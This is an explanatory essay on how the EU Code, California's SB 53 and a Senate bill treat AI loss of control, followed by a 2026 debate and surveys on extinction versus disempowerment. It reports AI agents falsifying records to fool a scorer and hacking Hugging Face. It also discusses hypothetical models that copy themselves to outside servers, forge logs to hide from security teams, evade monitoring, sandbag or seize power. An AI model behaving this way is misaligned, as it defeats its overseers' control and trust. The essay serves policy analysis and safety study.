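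In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one will evade oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

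The Senate bill would be stricter in some ways. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill would not require developers to report incidents.

### An AI system that copies itself

Suppose an AI system copies itself to an outside server. Engineers find the copy and shut it down within a day, and nobody is hurt. The developer is large, follows the EU's Code, and trained the model with enough computing power to fall under all three texts.

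Under the Code, the developer would have five days from learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. The report would have to describe the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer could leave gaps if it acknowledged them, because the duty is to report what is known, according to act legal's guide *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also lists the exfiltration of model weights among serious incidents.

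Under the Code, the incident would be resolved only once the developer had shut down the copy and also assessed and reduced the risks behind the incident. A final report would be due within 60 days of resolution. The developer might also have to redo its full risk assessment, because the escape could undermine its earlier reasons for calling the model safe. If the system had tried to copy itself and failed, the attempt would be a "near miss". The developer would not have to report it separately, but it could still trigger a new assessment.

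In California, the developer would probably not have to report the escape. Theft or escape of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

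Whether a company must report an AI system's escape could therefore depend on how the system got out. If it used a permission that an employee had left open by mistake, the company would not have to report the escape. If it forged log entries so that the security team would not notice, the company might have 15 days to report it.

California legislators created this gap deliberately. An analysis for the Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

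The Senate bill, which has the broadest definition of the three, would classify the escape as a loss-of-control scenario because the system acted beyond the scope its designers intended. The developer would have no immediate duty, including no duty to report the escape, because the definition is meant to set what the government tests for. The Department of Energy might ask for information or test the model for similar behaviour.

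The answers are similar for the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so if it was following the Code, its first report was due by 25 July. Nobody had been hurt, so under California's law the question would be whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. They falsified records to fool an automated scorer, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could argue about whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, and whether the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

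### Why loss of control is easier to regulate than extinction

Californian officials used to connect loss of control with extinction more openly. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on the same subject, which an analysis for a California Assembly committee had described as a strong framework for dealing with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". SB 53 mentions loss of control but not extinction.

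Although the law does not mention extinction, it still covers the risk, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill more than 50 people. A company that honestly assesses catastrophic risk therefore has to consider extinction too. But the law has no higher category for extinction, so the maximum fine per violation would be the same whether a company ignored a risk to 51 people or to eight billion.

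The Senate bill would have the Department of Energy help Congress determine whether AI could escape human control or pose existential threats to humanity. It lists these as separate possibilities. It defines loss of control in seven parts but does not define an existential threat.

A practical reason for this difference is that a reporting duty works only for events that someone can observe and survive to report. A model that copies itself leaves traces on a server, and an investigator can check when the company found them. After extinction, nobody would be left to file a report, pay a fine or change the rules.

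Lawmakers could still regulate the risk of extinction in advance, just as they require engineers to show that a dam is unlikely to burst. For example, they could require a company to show that a model's chance of causing extinction was below one in a million before releasing it. But engineers can learn from past dam failures, while nobody has an agreed method for estimating the chance that a model will end humanity. Greenblatt's estimate, for example, depends heavily on a single guess. A regulator could much more easily repeat a test of whether a model tries to copy itself.

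Rules about loss of control can also apply before a catastrophe happens. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need to hear about incidents early enough to intervene before they become catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, also released the 2023 statement on extinction, so people who worry about extinction can support rules that don't mention it.

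People who put the conditional probability of extinction at 1% can support the same rules as people who put it at 90%. A bank might want to know about escaped AI systems because they could steal money. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presents the Senate bill as a way to protect national security, civil liberties and workers.

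### Whether the rules would prevent a catastrophe

The argument for acting early supports the Code more than SB 53. If a developer has to report a loss of control only after somebody is hurt, California may learn nothing from the harmless escapes that came first. SB 53's exception for deception helps, but it doesn't cover a system that escapes openly through a security flaw.

Broad wording creates the opposite problem. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French has broken a rule, so it fits the Senate bill's definition. This would matter little while officials used the definition only to plan tests. But if Congress copied it into a reporting duty, companies might have to report thousands of trivial errors, and an official could easily overlook a report about a model that had disabled its monitoring. The Apollo team warned about this danger of false alarms.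 The Code's treatment of near misses is a reasonable compromise, because developers have to consider them but don't have to report every one.

A harder problem is that the deadlines start only when a company notices something. An AI system that is good at hiding may never appear in a report, although it is more dangerous than one that its developer catches within a day. Suppose that models escape 20 times in each of two years. Companies notice 18 of the escapes in the first year but only eight in the second, because the models have become better at hiding. Reports fall by more than half and the rules seem to be working, although just as many models have escaped and more are still free.

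Companies might also concentrate on the failures they have to report. A developer could satisfy the regulator by fixing server permissions to prevent careless escapes, without learning whether a more capable model would try to take power. The fix would still be worthwhile, but it would do little about the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

The Code partly answers this objection by requiring developers to assess a model's tendencies as well as its past behaviour, including whether it might seek power, collude with other models or resist changes to its goals. How much this helps depends on whether their tests can reveal such tendencies in a model that may detect that it is being tested. The Code also requires developers to use methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, but it cannot guarantee that those methods work.

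Rules about loss of control also don't address people who kill with an AI they control. All three texts deal with this danger separately from loss of control. The Code has an entry for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, SB 53 covers expert-level help in making such weapons, and the Senate bill covers the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries will turn AI into a weapon.

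The number of legal reports, like the earlier count of reported incidents, will be a poor guide to how likely people are to lose control of AI permanently. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. If the first summary lists no losses of control, that will be only weak evidence that none occurred, because a model could escape many times without appearing in it if no one was hurt.

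## The 2026 debate over what the field should prioritise

Lawmakers can write rules about loss of control without deciding whether it would lead to extinction. People choosing a career or giving away money may have to decide, because time or money spent on vaccines can't also go towards preventing a coup. In 2026, longtermists, who think improving the far future is a moral priority, argued about how much of their effort should still go into preventing extinction.

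Hutchinson raised the question in May on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. She noticed that longtermists very often worked to prevent events that would kill everyone a decade earlier, but that many now worked on dangers humanity would survive, especially extreme concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else. She found little writing explaining the change.

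### Hutchinson's case for extinction

Hutchinson's argument starts from how hard it is to change the far future on purpose. The effects of most actions fade, often within years. Someone who improves a country's constitution today can't expect it to matter in a million years, because the country will probably not exist by then. Extinction seems different, because if humans die out in the next decade, they will still be extinct in a million years. Hutchinson therefore calls it a clear lock-in event.

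She thinks the distinction affects some practical choices. People who care mainly about extinction should put more into defences against engineered diseases. They should also worry more about misaligned AI than about people misusing AI, because an AI might have aims so alien that the future it pursues has no people in it, while humans who seize power usually want other humans around.

Several changes might justify the shift away from extinction. AI systems understand human wishes better than many people expected ten years ago. When their aims differ from ours, the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to complete its task. AI has also improved steadily and fairly fast, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control a superintelligence but may not give governments time to adapt. The US federal government also seems unusually opposed to AI safety laws and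 less respectful of the separation of powers than before.

The point about understandable aims has been less reassuring since the July breach of Hugging Face. Investigators could work out what the agents involved were trying to do, but this did not make them easier to stop.

Hutchinson suspected that some causes of the shift were not good reasons for it. The turnover on OpenAI's board had made people more aware of how much some leading figures want power. Concentration of power also worries many people who find extinction far-fetched, so longtermists who want allies have an incentive to emphasise it. She came to give more priority to dangers that humanity would survive, but was nervous that she was partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist".

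### MacAskill's two probabilities

William MacAskill, who wrote the one paper that Hutchinson named as a notable exception to the silence, replied the next day. He thinks AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future", not about preventing the kind of extinction that would leave no long-term future. In most of the futures he imagines where AI disempowers humanity, the human species survives, and in essentially all of them AI still spreads to the stars. He expects that even if an engineered disease killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable.

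He supported this by estimating a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth's civilisation.

These are not the chances of extinction and of disempowerment. The table applies his two descriptions to some possible events.

| Event by 2100 | Ends all chance of spreading to the stars (under 1%) | Affects the long-term value of civilisation (over 50%) |
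|---|---|---|
| A disaster leaves Earth unable to support complex life | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills every human and settles the galaxy | No | Yes |
| AI takes power, and humans live on without influence | No | Yes |
| A dictator with obedient AI makes his rule permanent | No | Yes |
| Governments agree on fair rules for settling space, and the rules last | No | Yes |

MacAskill's lower figure does not include the second row, even though that row is human extinction. His higher figure is not a 50% chance of catastrophe, because it includes the good outcome in the last row. He adds that the higher figure would fall if it counted only events whose effects on the future people could predict, but not by enough to change his conclusion.

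Someone could accept MacAskill's figure of under 1% and still think human extinction fairly likely. If there were a 30% chance that AI disempowered humanity by 2100, and a 20% chance that people then died out before that date, the chance of extinction by this route would be 6%. None of that 6% would count towards MacAskill's figure if AI went on to settle the stars. The 20% is close to what MacAskill's own estimate of survival after disempowerment implies.

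Other readers questioned the lower figure. One asked whether it allowed for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which some scientists fear immune systems could not fight. The reader added that within the next 75 years people may invent easier ways to destroy the world. Such a disaster could wipe out other species as well as humanity, which would weaken MacAskill's argument about another species evolving.

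Another reader asked whether, if MacAskill is right, AI safety is more about empowering the right people than about aligning any particular technology. It is about both, because no group, however good its intentions, will guide the future if nobody can align AI, and who owns an AI matters a great deal if it reliably obeys its owner.

### Whether only extinction lasts

Ben Millwood, another commenter, objected to the claim that extinction is special. He argued that preventing extinction changes the far future only if the risk is high now and very low afterwards. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, preventing extinction today would gain it about 1,000 more years on average. If the risk instead fell to one in 100,000 per century, it would gain about 10 million years.

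People who expect the risk to fall usually point to space settlement, because a disaster on one planet could no longer kill everyone. Millwood replies that settlement might also preserve ideas and social structures, because a settlement a thousand light years away would be hard to conquer or reform as well as hard to destroy. If so, the values of the first settlers could last as long as the species.

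Hutchinson agreed that the first settlements were a more plausible lock-in than most, but she tentatively expected later, faster spacecraft to overtake the first ones. She also thought AI might help a dictatorship last. Such governments have often fallen when the dictator died, and an AI-run copy of his mind would not die of old age. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a great deal of it.

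Vasco Grilo made a different objection, that a permanent result does not imply that each person who worked for it made a permanent difference. Even if a European ban on battery cages for hens lasted forever, a campaigner who helped pass it might only have brought it forward by three to ten years, because somebody else would have got it passed eventually. The objection also applies to work on extinction, but less strongly, since nobody can prevent an extinction after it has happened.

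The answer also depends on how demanding someone's idea of a good future is. Survival is nearly all that matters if almost any surviving civilisation would achieve most of the possible value, but if only a few kinds would, humanity could survive and still miss most of it. Hutchinson accepted that this matters, but said that people had been making the argument since the late 2010s, so it could not by itself explain why longtermists had recently changed their minds.

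In *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, JKM (2026) argues that longtermists overemphasise both human extinction and human disempowerment. Humanity might spread factory farming to other planets or create digital minds that suffer, so its survival is not obviously good for everyone affected. On this view, disempowerment is bad only if people would have made a better future than whatever replaced them. JKM cites an argument that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover because current AI systems are nicer than people, but concedes that an AI that is nice in training may not be nice once it has power. One reason to take this concession seriously is that agents attacked Hugging Face after recognising that doing so was unethical.

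JKM also distinguishes losing influence to AI from losing it to other people, since "disempowerment" can mean either. If AI took people's jobs, wealth and power could pass from most people to the owners of capital. Better alignment would do little to prevent this and might even help the owners. Taxes or competition law could help prevent it, though they wouldn't make AI any easier to control.

### What people at the February summit wanted

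Three months before Hutchinson's post, the Centre for Effective Altruism held the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. Fifty-nine of those who answered a survey agreed to make their answers public. The organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

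The comments show how differently people read the question, though their percentages all went into the same median. One person put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today were gone. By that reading, a world with no living humans might not be disempowerment, or perhaps even a catastrophe. A third thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, and a fourth thought it quite likely if people gave up control.

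The organisers also asked whether the field should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin" to various dangers. They scored the answers from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Area of work | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Improving the futures in which humanity survives | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

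Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on human takeover. The negative score for misaligned takeover came almost entirely from people who expected human-level AI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment.

The two parts of the survey are oddly mismatched. Attendees most wanted the field to work on the danger of a human dictatorship, but a strict reader might not include that in the 25%, because a dictator is human and humanity would still direct AI through him. Someone could believe that extinction and disempowerment by AI were both unlikely and still have good reason to answer "much more" on human takeover.

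One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them a reading list that included widely read essays on human takeover, and then polled them. He thought the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them, though he did not have full data. Another critic named five groups with distinct views, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

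The critic who objected to the guest list also found "on the margin" confusing. Some people might have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another. Others might have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything. A score of −0.14 could then mean anything from "cut this work" to "this already has enough".

Neglect probably explains much of the result. MacAskill guessed that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on AI-enabled concentration of human power. If one cause has £100 million a year and another has £1 million, an extra £1 million adds 1% to the first and doubles the second. A person could therefore think misaligned AI is the greater danger and still give the money to the less-funded cause.

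MacAskill also polled 16 people at the summit, asking where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. The result agrees with the larger survey but adds little independent evidence, because his sample was small and came from the same event, and he warned that his respondents were probably not typical.

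Opinion may have shifted since the summit, which took place five months before the Hugging Face breach. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano's quoted words describe loss of control, although the headline refers to extinction.

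### How wording changes the estimates

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about extreme outcomes since 2016. Like the summit organisers, it combines extinction and disempowerment in one question, asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from its 2023 survey.

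The newest survey round came out in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

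Nobody can recover a probability of extinction from these answers. One researcher might answer 10% because she thinks there is a 9% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that people survive without power. Another might reverse the two numbers and also answer 10%, although he thinks the chance of extinction is only 1%. Portfolio warns about this, but headlines often drop the second half of the question. Axios found a similar ambiguity in "p(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because some people count only literal extinction and others count a wider set of outcomes.

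In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the question and reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract people from present harms such as discrimination. In the newest round of the survey, 83% of researchers considered AI-assisted false information a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

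Organisers of a debate at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question for their audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer before the debate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The difference may partly be due to changes in the question, since the organisers added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space. People who attend a debate on existential risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

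*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median was again 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. But permanent disempowerment by AI is already a kind of loss of control, so this answer is partly built into the question, and it doesn't show how often loss of control would kill people.

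The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had a separate question about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions on general topics, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so even this question did not require everyone to die. RAND's Michael Vermeer argued that a few thousand survivors might rebuild the population, but under the tournament's definition humanity would still have counted as extinct.

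The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at about 1%, and the experts put it at about 6%. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause. Tournament participants also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put this at about 2% and the experts at 12%.

Astral Codex Ten contrasts the forecasters' low extinction figures with Toby Ord's estimate of 16%, which it also describes as a chance of extinction. But Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which is broader, so part of the gap could come from different definitions rather than different expectations about the future.

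| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100, from any cause | About 1% |
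| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | About 6% |

Subtracting the tournament's figures from the others would not give a valid estimate of the probability of disempowerment, because the groups consist of different people who answered in different years and with different deadlines. A clean comparison would require asking the same people for both probabilities separately.

The tournament has not shown whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Accuracy over three years may not carry over to forecasts of extinction by 2100.

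Newer studies mostly use other thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population. The same institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on a project with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. One description of bad outcomes in that project included falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts on 24 risks. According to MIT Sloan, these experts thought that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further action. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, so a financial crash with no deaths could qualify.

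Even "our extinction" can be ambiguous. In an earlier forum debate, *Discussion Thread*, the organisers asked whether it was better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive, and defined "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Some voters noticed that an AI that killed every human would count as a survivor under this definition. One ignored the definition because it departed so far from common sense. An organiser proposed counting such a world as extinction only if the AI had no moral value, but people would then have to agree on which machines matter morally before they could decide whether extinction had occurred.

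### Two ways to halve the danger

The formula from the first section shows why separate estimates are useful. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that people permanently lose control of AI, a 25% chance of extinction if they do (Greenblatt's figure for a takeover), and a 1% chance of extinction if they don't. Her chance of extinction is

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.058, or 5.8%.

She could try to reduce any of the three numbers. For simplicity, the table treats everyone who survives a permanent loss of control as disempowered.

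| What she halves | Extinction | Survival without control | Either outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| The chance of losing control | 3.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| The chance of extinction after losing control | 3.3% | 17.5% | 20.8% |
| The chance of extinction while people keep control | 5.4% | 15.0% | 20.4% |

If she cares only about extinction, the second and third rows are almost equally good. But only the second also prevents disempowerment. In the third row, the chance that people survive without control rises by 2.5 percentage points, because some people who would have died live under AI rule instead.

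A joint question measures the last column. If researchers found a way to halve the chance of extinction after a takeover, the correct answer to AI Impacts' question would not change, even though the discovery might save humanity.

The second row's advantage depends on how good life without control would be. If human survival with control has a value of 1, extinction 0, and survival without control v, then halving the chance of losing control adds 0.099 − 0.075v to the expected value of the future. Halving the chance of extinction after control is lost adds 0.025v.

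If v is 0.5, the gains are 0.0615 and 0.0125, so halving the chance of losing control is nearly five times as valuable. If v is 0.9, it is only 1.4 times as valuable, and the two are equal when v is 0.99. Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today might set v near 0.9, while a longtermist who thinks AI would waste the galaxy might set it near zero.

The calculation leaves out how hard each change would be. With v at 0.5, work that reduces deaths after a takeover would still be better if halving the risk of those deaths took less than a fifth of the effort.

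### Which work depends on the distinction

Biological defence becomes a higher priority if extinction is the main concern. Better detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccines lower the chance of extinction whether or not people lose control of AI, but they do little to prevent that loss of control. Tobias Häberli of Pivotal, which was starting a biological defence fellowship, described the programme as more singularly focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. MacAskill expects intelligent life to evolve again after human extinction. If he is right, longtermists have less reason to favour biological defence, but preventing a pandemic would still matter for the people it would kill.

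Deals with AI systems are harder to rank because they can serve either purpose. A company might promise a misaligned model money or computing power if it admits its aims instead of trying to escape. If the model accepts, people may keep control. Alternatively, people might help an AI in return for a promise to spare them. That promise can prevent extinction but not disempowerment, and the help may make a takeover easier, so someone with a low v should be wary of this second kind of deal.

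Someone who cares only about extinction would give low priority to limits on concentrated human power, such as independent courts that can inspect how a government uses AI, because a dictator normally wants people to rule. Those limits matter much more to someone who cares about who guides the future. A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that the two concerns may also be connected. A ruler who relies on AI to stay in power might hand more decisions to it, and a misaligned system would then have only one government to deceive. In that case, preventing a dictatorship would also lower the chance of extinction.

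People who fear extinction and people who fear disempowerment by AI both have reason to support alignment work, because AI systems that reliably did what their developers intended would be less likely to take power and less likely to kill anyone afterwards. Whether additional money should go to alignment or to work on preventing human dictatorship is a separate question. The summit attendees leaned towards the latter, which is the less crowded cause.

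Slowing AI development also helps with both, by giving people more time to prepare. Governments could use that time to limit the power of AI companies, and researchers could use it to work on alignment. Hutchinson lists a slowdown among measures useful against many dangers, along with protection for employees who report problems at AI companies. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were nevertheless evenly divided. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.
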